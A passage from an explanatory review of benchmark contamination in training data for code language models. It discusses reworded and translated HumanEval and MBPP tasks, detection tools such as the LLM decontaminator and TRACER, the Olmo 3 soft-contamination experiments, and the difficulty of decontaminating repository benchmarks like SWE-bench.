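| HumanEval itself | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded Python versions | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| C versions | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Versions in all five other languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 at the time, so a small model could match it without training on any task in its original wording. Training on the C versions alone raised the Python score by about 12 points, which makes translated benchmark tasks a real risk for datasets such as MultiPL-T's.

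These figures are close to a worst case, because CodeLlama trained only on versions of the test. In a public instruction set, a few reworded benchmark tasks are scattered among tens of thousands of others, and a model probably learns less from each of them.

### The LLM decontaminator

To find reworded tasks, Yang and colleagues built a tool called the LLM decontaminator. For each benchmark task, it uses embeddings to find the k most similar training examples, then prompts GPT-4 to judge whether each one is a reworded version of the task. Taking the k nearest examples avoids the need for a similarity cut-off.

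The team tested it on 100 pairs of original and reworded HumanEval tasks and 100 random pairs. It had an F1 score of 0.995 for rewording in Python and 0.974 for translation into C. The better of two embedding models scored 0.938 and 0.774. A 10-gram rule scored zero on both, as expected, because the rewriting procedure was designed to evade such rules. The random pairs made the test fairly easy, since two random programming tasks seldom resemble each other.

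With k = 1, the tool found reworded HumanEval tasks in public datasets: 26 of the 164 in CodeExercise-Python (15.9%), 21 in Code Alpaca (12.8%) and 13 in Evol-Instruct-Code (7.9%). In one Code Alpaca match, both tasks are to sum the numbers from 1 to n. HumanEval's solution uses Python's built-in `sum`, while Code Alpaca's adds the numbers in a loop.

That exercise appears in many tutorials, so it could have been written without copying HumanEval. Such a match probably also has little effect on the score, because most models can already add up numbers. If a model could solve none of the 21 matched tasks before and learned them all from Code Alpaca, the direct gain would be 12.8 points. The real gain must be smaller, although the tool checked only the nearest example and may have missed some copies.

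### Copies that string matching had left behind

Many generated datasets take their seeds from public code, so benchmark solutions in that code can end up in the datasets. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for such solutions in parts of the Stack and of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The Stack had already been decontaminated for HumanEval and MBPP by string matching.

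The researchers compared each benchmark solution, character by character, with every passage of the same length in the Stack and kept the 500 closest. They then compared these passages with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that works on syntax trees and ignores names. They counted a solution as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score. By this standard, the Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of the HumanEval tasks and 20.8% of the MBPP tasks.

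StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 41.6% of the MBPP tasks overall but only 33.8% of those without a perfect match in the Stack. This implies that it solved about 71% of the tasks with one. The matched tasks are unlikely to have been easier, because models trained on the Pile, which contained solutions to only 3.6% of the MBPP tasks, generally did worse on them than on the rest. The same comparison doesn't work for HumanEval, because the Stack and the Pile contain many of the same solutions.

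A close match between short programs can be a coincidence. One MBPP task asks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and its solution compares the length of the list with the number of distinct elements. The matching program that Riddell and colleagues found in the Stack has the same structure but tests a property of a graph. A model could learn the technique from it without seeing the task.

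### Retraining on cleaned instruction sets

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, noticed that some instruction sets produced models with high HumanEval scores and unremarkable LiveCodeBench scores. They measured each dataset's overlap with HumanEval using

leakage = average over benchmark tasks t of [ largest value over training examples r of |G(t) ∩ G(r)| / |G(t)| ]

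where G is the set of n-grams in a text. A leakage of 100% means that, for every benchmark task, some training example contains all of its n-grams. Most datasets scored around 5%. The team took three with higher scores, removed examples until the leakage was about 5%, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset before and after.

| Dataset | Leakage (%) | Examples removed | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
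|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Feedback | 30.5 → 4.6 | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2 → 4.9 | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9 → 4.8 | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |

A model trained on Code-Feedback solved 12 fewer HumanEval tasks when 2,249 of the dataset's 66,383 examples were removed, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. This is the pattern one would expect from contamination. Some training examples were also almost identical to HumanEval tasks.

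The other two datasets are harder to interpret. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct had the highest leakage, but cleaning it lowered the HumanEval score by only 2.4 points and the LiveCodeBench score by almost as much. Removing copies of HumanEval problems can't easily explain the drop on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that their n-gram filter missed some copies, which would explain why the HumanEval score stayed high. Random variation between training runs could also account for differences of this size, and the team doesn't report a control run with the same number of examples removed at random.

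Other searches support the finding that the Magicoder dataset contains HumanEval tasks. *WaveCoder* (2023) compares embeddings of the solutions and reports serious leakage in a version of the dataset. *RefineCoder* (2025) uses Wang and colleagues' measure and finds severe leakage in Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, Evol-CodeAlpaca and Code-Feedback. Its team had a reason to look for leakage, since their own model performed worse than models trained on these datasets.

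The way developers made these datasets may explain the leakage. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite existing tasks into more complex ones, so a benchmark task among the seeds can survive in altered form. OSS-Instruct starts from fragments of public code, and *RefineCoder* describes the resulting dataset as entirely free of leakage.

An n-gram measure can miss a benchmark task that has been reworded. HumanEval has a task that asks whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket. The OSS-Instruct dataset contains the same task with a much longer description and a different function name. *Learning on the Job* (2025) still uses a filter that would miss this pair. The filter removes a code example only if it shares a run of 32 tokens with a benchmark task or has a text similarity of at least 0.75 to one.

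### Four degrees of overlap

The bracket example comes from *TRACER*, in which Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue that a yes or no is too crude a description of contamination. They sort pairs of tasks, one from a benchmark and one from training data, into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | One solution would serve for both | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
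| Nearly identical | The same problem with small changes | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
| Shared logic | Different goals, same core method | Return the longest string, breaking ties alphabetically | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | No meaningful overlap | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a weighted graph |

The categories are hard to separate even in these examples. The two tasks about the longest string differ only in a rule for ties, so they would fit "nearly identical" just as well.

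TRACER assigns the categories in four stages.

1. **Normalise.** A language model rewrites every task description in the same short style.
2. **Triage.** An embedding model compares each benchmark task with each training task. Pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or more count as functionally identical, and pairs at 0.6 or below count as unrelated.
3. **Verify.** A language model reads each remaining pair and chooses one of the four categories.
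4. **Screen.** A language model looks for trivial tasks, which correspond to a single built-in function, and drops any pair that contains one.

To test the method, the team combined three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench) with three instruction sets (Code Alpaca, Evol-CodeAlpaca and OSS-Instruct). They sampled pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5. Two team members labelled each pair independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 540 test pairs, 29 were functionally identical, 108 were nearly identical, 128 shared logic and 275 were unrelated.

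To allow comparison with earlier tools, Di and colleagues counted the first three categories as contaminated. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated pairs that the method flagged. TRACER and the LLM decontaminator both used GPT-5.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
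| Program comparison adapted from Riddell and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| LLM decontaminator | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Embedding cut-off alone | Not given | Not given | 0.58 |
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

### What the comparison measures

The LLM decontaminator looks for reworded versions of the same task, so it should not flag pairs that share only logic. Such pairs make up 128 of the 265 counted as contaminated here, so a perfect detector of reworded and slightly altered tasks would have a recall of only 0.52.

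However, the broad definition doesn't explain all of the difference. At a recall of 0.17, the tool found about 45 pairs. Even if none of these were shared-logic pairs, it would have found only about a third of the 137 that were functionally or nearly identical. It may have found all 29 functionally identical pairs and few of the others, but the paper doesn't break down its results by category.

The low score for embeddings also depends on the test. Since 49% of the pairs are contaminated, a rule that flagged every pair would have a precision of 0.49, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.66, higher than the embedding cut-off's 0.58. Di and colleagues selected the pairs using embeddings, so the test excludes the obviously unrelated pairs that embeddings reject most easily. Yang and colleagues' random pairs had the opposite effect. An embedding cut-off can therefore be useful for discarding most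 of a large dataset but still be poor at judging what remains.

The team's other experiments support using embeddings that way. The team removed or replaced one stage at a time and measured the average F1 score across the four categories.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| All four stages | 0.91 |
| Without normalising | 0.72 |
| Without triage | 0.89 |
| Embedding cut-offs instead of verification | 0.37 |
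| Without screening out trivial tasks | 0.74 |

Triage hardly changed the accuracy, but it reduced the number of pairs GPT-5 had to process from 171,654 to 13,489 and the cost from about $1,636 to $129. Normalising affected accuracy much more, probably because an embedding model produces dissimilar vectors for a short benchmark description and a long, conversational training task even when both describe the same function. The choice of language model also matters, and the full method scored 0.72 with Qwen3-14B in place of GPT-5.

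TRACER's results are hard to compare with earlier counts because its final stage screens out trivial tasks. The prompt for that stage gives finding the maximum of a list as an example of a trivial task, so the stage would discard the paper's own example of functionally identical tasks. Discarding trivial tasks is reasonable if the aim is to find overlaps that inflate scores, since a model will solve such tasks anyway. But a method that counts every reworded task, such as Yang and colleagues', will report more contamination in the same dataset.

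Some of the labels are also debatable. The annotators labelled a task that checks a file name and one that checks an email address as having shared logic, so the pair counts as contaminated. They labelled a task that keeps only the integers in a list as unrelated to one that removes the odd numbers, although both filter a list by a simple test. GPT-5 confused neighbouring categories in 22 of its 59 errors.

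An F1 score of 0.92 means that TRACER's labels usually match its makers' judgments about which tasks are related. Di and colleagues didn't train any models on the pairs, so their results don't show how much each category raises a benchmark score. A model trained to check email addresses may get better at checking file names, but most people would consider that learning rather than contamination.

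### Removing similar examples and random ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on scores directly in *To See is Not to Master* and found almost none. Their method, PriCoder, teaches a model to use an unfamiliar software library. The model writes training tasks and solutions from the library's documentation, and the team keeps those that pass a syntax check, generated tests and an LLM judge. For one benchmark, they wrote 169 new tasks for ndonnx, a little-known Python library first released in 2024. Training on 20,000 generated examples raised the pass@1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 23.4% to 48.0%.

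The team then removed generated examples that resembled the benchmark, about 8% of the total. These were the examples that used exactly the same set of library functions as a benchmark solution, the 5% with descriptions most similar to those in the benchmark, and the 5% with the most similar solutions. For comparison, they removed the same number at random from the original dataset and trained another model on the rest.

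| Model | Training examples | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | All 20,000 | 47.99 | 62.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 18,346, most similar removed | 46.63 | 57.82 |
| Qwen 7B | 18,346, random ones removed | 46.75 | 58.44 |
| Llama 8B | All 20,000 | 32.31 | 50.57 |
| Llama 8B | 18,432, most similar removed | 32.25 | 49.52 |
| Llama 8B | 18,432, random ones removed | 32.43 | 49.58 |

Removing similar examples instead of random ones changed pass@1 by at most 0.18 points. For Qwen, removing the most similar examples lowered pass@5 by 4.9 points, and random removal lowered it by 4.3. The paper doesn't explain why losing 8% of the data at random had such a large effect. Without the random comparison, a reader would probably have blamed the similar examples for the drop. The phi-1 and Code-Feedback experiments both lack this comparison. Removing 2,249 random examples from Code-Feedback would show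 how much of the 7.3-point fall in that experiment was due to benchmark copies.

Another experiment rules out that the models had merely learned the task format. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on examples for a different library in a similar format, and its pass@1 on the ndonnx tasks was 23.6%, almost the same as with no training.

The result doesn't carry over to HumanEval. The ndonnx tasks were new and the models had almost no knowledge of the library, so they had no memorised benchmark solutions to reproduce. Only 0.57% of Qwen's examples used the same set of functions as any benchmark solution. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model asked for Python exercises may well have been trained on its tasks many times. The experiment shows that generated data can produce large gains without relying on near-copies, but it doesn't show that near-copies are harmless.

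The filter may also have left some related examples in the training set. It removed a fixed share of the set rather than every example above a chosen similarity, and it ranked examples by embeddings, which can miss a thoroughly rewritten task. Less similar examples can also raise scores. Makora's model gained nearly 16 points from training on other KernelBench tasks instead of tasks from outside the benchmark.

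Variation between runs could also hide a small effect. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure four times with newly generated data, the scores had standard deviations of 0.33 to 1.49 points. If two scores each vary by one point, their difference typically varies by about 1.4, so the similar examples could have raised scores by a point or two without the comparison revealing it. A much larger effect is unlikely, because the team got nearly identical results from the two kinds of removal when they repeated the comparison with a third model at several dataset sizes.

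## Reworded test problems in the Olmo 3 training data

Instruction sets are a small part of the text a model trains on, and companies rarely publish the rest. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the full training data of its Olmo 3 models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Ari Spiesberger, Juan Vazquez and colleagues searched this data for reworded benchmark tasks, then trained models on such tasks to measure the effect on scores. Open data let them do the search and helped with the measurement, because it is hard to measure the effect of a duplicate if the model may already have trained on one.

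The Olmo developers had tried to remove benchmark tasks from their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes their filter, which looks for n-grams that a training document shares with a benchmark. They used it mainly on the data for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, because earlier research had found that models memorise the most near the end of training.

The fine-tuning data, used even later in training, still contained test items. The reinforcement learning data included word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the developers report scores. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues say the copies probably caused the rise. Some of it may still be real progress, since the score had risen ten points in the previous stage, where the team found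 no copies.

### A search in two stages

In the main search, the team looked for duplicates of 257 MBPP tasks and 468 Codeforces contest problems. They embedded all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the earlier training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each benchmark task, they kept the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity to it, then took either the 100 closest of those or 100 at random.

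In the second stage, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text duplicated the task, and another pass rechecked the texts it had accepted. To measure the judge's errors, team members labelled some pairs by hand and had the judge label each pair ten times. The table shows how often it labelled a pair as a duplicate. The correct rate is 100% in the first three rows and 0% in the others.

| Team's label for the training text | CodeForces | MBPP |
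|---|---|---|
| Almost the same wording | 100% | 100% (one pair) |
| Same task in other words | 100% | 96.5% |
| More general task that includes the benchmark task | 70% | 83.5% |
| Solves only part of the benchmark task | 4% | 5.5% |
| Shares a technique only | 0% | Not used |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge missed more duplicates than it invented, so the team considers its counts too low. However, even a small rate of false matches adds up when each task has 100 candidates. To label more pairs, the team trained smaller models on Gemini's labels. In a test, the one for CodeForces wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicates, or 0.8%. At that rate, a task with 100 unrelated candidates would get at least one false match with probability

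1 − (381/384)^100 = 0.54

The recheck is there to remove such mistakes, so the final count for CodeForces depends heavily on how well it works.

### What the search found

The team found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the CodeForces tasks. The MBPP result is reliable because the closest text alone was a duplicate for 90% of the tasks, a figure too high for false matches to explain. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces tasks. The rest of the 75.9% came from less similar texts, where false matches are a bigger concern.

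Both figures also depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. The team sorted 1,150 CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by how the two texts in each pair differed.

| Relation of the training text to the benchmark task | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
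| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

In some of these pairs, one problem is clearly a copy of the other. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. The fine-tuning data contains a reworded version of the same game, with the same names and the same limits of 500 test cases and 5,000 cakes, so whoever wrote it must have started from the original.

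Others probably arose independently. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the training data contains this C function:

```c
double VolSphere(double x){
    return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);
}
```

The judge marked the two as equivalent, and they address the same task. But C drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, so `4/3` is 1 and the function returns a volume a quarter too small. The function would pass a compile check, and a model that learned from it would get the benchmark task wrong.

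The last category is the hardest to call contamination. Another MBPP task asks for the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of a binary string. The team matched it with a training example that finds the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the solver has to think of that conversion. Textbooks teach algorithms so that students can apply them to problems that look different.

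### What standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the methods removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

The broad definition accounts for part of this failure, since a filter that compares wording can't be expected to match two different problems with the same algorithm. But even if every pair the filters removed came from the other categories, they would have caught only about 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 1% of the MBPP pairs in those categories. They must also have missed more than a quarter of the CodeForces pairs that were almost word for word, because those made up 15.3% of the total.

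In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) found a similar weakness in 16 public datasets of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, two of them from the Olmo project. Two reviewers labelled pairs of training and benchmark problems without seeing similarity scores. On datasets held back for testing, exact matching found 7% of the confirmed overlaps among the candidate pairs. Adding n-gram and MinHash comparisons raised this to 30%, and a method that included an LLM judge found 98%. Xin's definition of overlap is narrower, because it excludes problems with the same template but different numbers.

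Without a judge, an embedding filter made the opposite error and flagged distinct problems as duplicates. In a sample of 80 training problems, a cosine cut-off of 0.80 would have removed 59, at least 52 of which were distinct from every benchmark problem they resembled. In the Olmo data, by contrast, 60% to 85% of the code pairs above 0.8 were duplicates. The two studies used different embedding models, subjects and definitions of a duplicate, so their results at the same cut-off are not directly comparable.

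Developers have been slow to change their methods. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Eight described only methods that compare wording, and the ninth, Gemini 2.5, mentioned a semantic method without explaining it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, still uses a modified version of the Olmo filter and acknowledges that the filter won't find a paraphrased or translated benchmark item. The paper reports matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset, but that figure doesn't include contamination the filter missed.

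Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which an LLM judge reviews a shortlist of suspicious examples. In two tests, the judge caught 87.5% and 79.1% of the contamination that the team had planted. The filter removed 20,671 examples from the data used after pretraining. These made up about 0.09% of that data but matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

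### Training on half of MBPP

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on versions of the items in half of a benchmark, then testing it on both halves. Improvement on only the seen half would suggest that the model had learned those particular items, while improvement on the unseen half would mean that it had also learned something that applies to the rest of the benchmark. As a control, they tested the model on a different benchmark in the same field to see whether the improvement extended beyond the first benchmark.

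For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five new descriptions and five new Python solutions for each task. The team checked the solutions against the original tests and rejected any that were too similar to earlier ones. For comparison, they trained other versions of the model either on exact copies of the tasks or on texts from Olmo's training data that resembled MBPP tasks but were not duplicates. They used HumanEval as the control.

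| Training of Olmo 3 Instruct | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts | 48.8 | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The untrained model and the one trained on similar texts have a single MBPP score each, which the table repeats in both columns.

Exact copies added 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected from memorisation. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. The 1.5-point difference roughly measures what the model learned about particular tasks, so most of the improvement seems to have come from more general learning.

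This split is uncertain because the halves were not equally difficult. According to the first version of the paper, the untrained model scored about 6 points higher on the unseen half. If its scores were 43.4 and 49.4, semantic duplicates added 11.7 points on the seen half and 4.2 on the unseen half, which makes the part of the gain specific to the seen tasks much larger. Each MBPP score also has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gains of 7 to 9 points could be partly due to chance.

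The similar texts came from data that Olmo 3 had already trained on, while the duplicates were newly written by a stronger model, so the small gain from the similar texts doesn't show that only duplicates help. A better comparison would have used new tasks written by Claude Opus 4.5 that were unrelated to any in MBPP.

### Why HumanEval rose as well

The paper argues that training on duplicates produces "shallow" generalisation, which helps with the rest of the same benchmark but not with related ones. The HumanEval result contradicts this. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks, the model's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. This 11.7-point gain is larger than either MBPP gain, both in points and relative to its standard error.

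The team suggests that the duplicates were rich and varied enough to require some generalisation. The instructions for writing them support this explanation, since each new solution had to use a different approach from the earlier ones and explain every line in a comment above it. The dataset therefore resembled a short Python course written by a much stronger model. Exact copies had no such variety, and training on them lowered the HumanEval score by 6 points.

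Direct overlap between the benchmarks may also have contributed. MBPP and HumanEval include some of the same common exercises, so a reworded MBPP task can also be a semantic duplicate of a HumanEval task.

A control can also mislead if the model has already memorised it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this by giving four base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions, a benchmark question and letting them keep writing after their answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other HumanEval problems in order, with the official solutions and a typing error from the original. Across all runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, while MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%. HumanEval would be useless as a control for the first two models. Olmo 3 wasn't tested, but its score of 55.3% before the extra training makes memorisation on that scale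 unlikely.

### Puzzles that gave a clearer pattern

Most of the evidence for shallow generalisation comes from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The team used its 250 murder mysteries, in which the reader must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program builds a tree of facts for each mystery, and a language model turns the tree into a story. To make a semantic duplicate, the team generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes changing branches that didn't affect the answer.

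Olmo 3 Instruct scored 66.0% on the mysteries before the extra training. After training on semantic duplicates of half of them, it scored between 85.7% and 87.9% on both halves, about as well as after training on exact copies. Its score on TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of detective stories, stayed between 28% and 30%.

All the mysteries follow the same scheme, so a model that learns to solve some of them has a good method for the others. This could explain the large gain on the unseen half without any leakage. TrueDetective is also a weak control, because it is very hard for a small model and its standard error of about 3.3 points could easily mask a modest improvement in reasoning.

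ZebraLogic gave a different result. Exact copies raised the score from 36.9% to 48.4% on the seen half and 43.4% on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates hardly helped, and with one version, which had new wording, new categories and reordered clues, the score fell to about 28% on both halves. The control was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that have little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was much closer to its benchmark than the other controls were to theirs, and it was the only control whose score rose substantially. The evidence that gains stay within one benchmark is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, and for code the evidence suggests that they carry over to similar benchmarks.

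### An attempt at a realistic dose

Like the earlier experiment with reworded HumanEval tasks, training only on duplicates is close to a worst case. The team therefore designed an experiment with what they considered a realistic share of duplicates, which they estimated from the MBPP search:

1. For each MBPP task, they took the 0.1% of training texts most similar to it.
2. In a random sample of 100 of these texts, an average of 40 were duplicates of the task.
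3. Since 40% of 0.1% is 0.04%, about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given task.
4. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples should therefore contain 4 duplicates of each task.
5. With 125 tasks in the seen half, that makes 125 × 4 = 500 duplicates, or 5% of the set.

The 5% is thus a total for all 125 tasks, and each task accounts for only 0.04%.

The experiment used the MuSR murder mysteries, not code. The team chose them because they had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in the Olmo data, so they could control exactly how many duplicates the model saw. But this also means that the data naturally contains almost no MuSR duplicates, and that the experiment applies a rate measured on simple Python tasks to a very different kind of benchmark.

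The rate may also be too high for code. If 0.04% of all training examples duplicated each MBPP task, duplicates of the 257 tasks would make up about 10% of the training data, unless many examples duplicated several tasks. That share is hard to believe for a corpus of mostly ordinary web pages, though it may be plausible for a set of programming exercises. CodeForces tasks had far fewer duplicates, only a few per task.

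The team fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates or exact copies. The table shows accuracy on MuSR after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Half of MuSR | Before | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
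| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Compared with training without duplicates, semantic duplicates added 13 to 17 points on the seen half and 10 to 11 on the unseen half, so about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain carried over to mysteries the models had not seen in any form. Before training, Olmo 3 scored 50%, the same as guessing between two suspects. Some of the gain may come from learning how to approach such a puzzle at all.

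The number of passes mattered as much as the share of duplicates. After five passes, Olmo 3 scored almost the same with semantic duplicates as without them. Ten passes is a lot for ordinary fine-tuning, and meant the model saw 40 duplicates of each seen task. The version trained without duplicates also got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. Compared with that version's scores after five passes, Olmo 3's gains from duplicates shrink to 13 points on the seen half and 5 on the unseen half.

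The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper, more for unseen items than for seen ones. In the first version, semantic duplicates gave Qwen3 no advantage on the unseen half. An intermediate version on a co-author's website, *soft contamination*, reports gains of 13 to 19 points on unseen items in its abstract, but its detailed results show 10 to 11 points, the same as the current version.

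### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied the effect of varying the number of exact copies of a test set in the training data. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set of 5,000 competition problems.

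With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, the models solved hardly more problems than with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 10 copies made up 0.2% of that model's training data and 100 copies made up 2%.

The test loss, calculated on the official solutions, reacted much earlier. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

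loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the loss that the curve approaches as C grows without limit. Without copies, E was 3.594. With just one copy, almost all the models already had a lower loss than that. If the curve holds for much larger models, no amount of training on clean data could achieve the same result. A single copy can therefore leave a clear trace in the loss without visibly raising the score.

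These models had only memorised the test. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores dropped to almost zero, even for models trained on hundreds of copies. In the Olmo study, by contrast, models learned from reworded tasks and improved on the originals. But the small models could solve almost none of the reworded problems even when trained without copies, so they had little mathematical ability to build on. The Olmo and Qwen models were at least 20 times as large and had already learned a great deal. The training data also differed. Training on identical copies rewards exact recall, which is less useful when the versions of a task vary.

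Later training can weaken the effect of contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained heavily contaminated models for longer on new data, the models' test loss rose because the copies became a smaller share of the training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies but raised it for those that had seen more, apparently because fine-tuning overwrote memorised solutions. A worse benchmark result after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the effect of contamination has faded, not that the model has lost skills.

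*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025) found that a model can forget 144 repetitions of a test item if its training data is more than five times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 7B trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the Chinchilla amount. Duplicates from early in its pretraining may therefore have little effect on its scores, while the model has had no time to forget those in the fine-tuning data. The prevalence figures count every duplicate equally, so they don't reflect this difference.

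Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models reproduced memorised answers less reliably when each token was chosen more randomly. This cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Longer solutions were also harder to reproduce. If the same holds for code, which they did not test, MBPP's short functions would be especially easy to memorise. They caution that their exact thresholds may not apply to larger models.

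### Leakage or useful practice

Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models to have more semantic duplicates in their training data than Olmo 3, because leading companies use larger training sets and many deliberately reword existing texts to produce more data. Such rewording was relatively rare in Olmo's pretraining data. But the team could study only a model with open data, and Olmo may not be typical. They stress that their results make benchmark gains harder to interpret but don't show that the gains are illusory. They also stress that it would be unfair to single out Olmo for contamination they could find only because its data is open.

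The paper also discusses a more basic objection: if people want models to handle common tasks, a developer may reasonably try to cover all of those tasks in training. For example, programmers often need to flatten a nested list, which is an MBPP task with several duplicates in the Olmo data. A model that has practised this many times is more useful for it, and a benchmark that rewards the practice measures a real ability. On this view, training on a benchmark's tasks is no worse than teaching a driver the manoeuvres that appear in a driving test.

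They accept this aim as legitimate but reply that developers should disclose it, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model will do on new problems. A model that has practised every common task may still fail on an uncommon one. The objection is also much stronger for MBPP than for CodeForces. Few users will ever need to solve a contest problem, such as working out how many cakes Alice can eat, so these problems matter mainly as a test of whether the model can solve something unfamiliar, and a reworded copy in the training data defeats that purpose.

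## Repository tasks and the withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

An MBPP task is a sentence and a few lines of code, so a filter can compare all of it with a training example. A repository task requires a model to change an entire software project, and no single passage contains the whole task.

The best-known benchmark of such tasks, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request, and the project's code from before the fix. The model works as an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands, and it writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests from the pull request that resolved the issue then grade the patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and others check that the patch breaks nothing else.

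Training data can overlap with any part of such a task.

| Part of the task | Where training data could contain it | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Other versions of the project | Its structure, and often the corrected code |
| Issue text | The GitHub page and its discussion | Where the fault lies |
| Patch | The pull request or release notes | The fix itself |
| Tests | Later versions of the project's test files | The names and values a patch must match |

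Comparing snippets misses most of this. One SWE-bench fix stops usernames from ending in a line break by changing `$` to `\Z` in two lines of Django, a web framework. The corrected line, `regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'`, has only three tokens if the quoted string counts as one, which is too short for a 10-gram rule to match. Including the neighbouring lines would make the passage long enough, but those lines are the same before and after the fix, so the rule could flag any version of the file. A release note that describes the change in words may share no code with it.

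### Inserting bugs into working projects

SWE-Gym, an early training set with 2,438 tasks from 11 projects, used SWE-bench's method of collecting real issues. This takes a lot of manual work because the tasks need working installations of old versions of each project. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) started from a working installation instead and added bugs to it.

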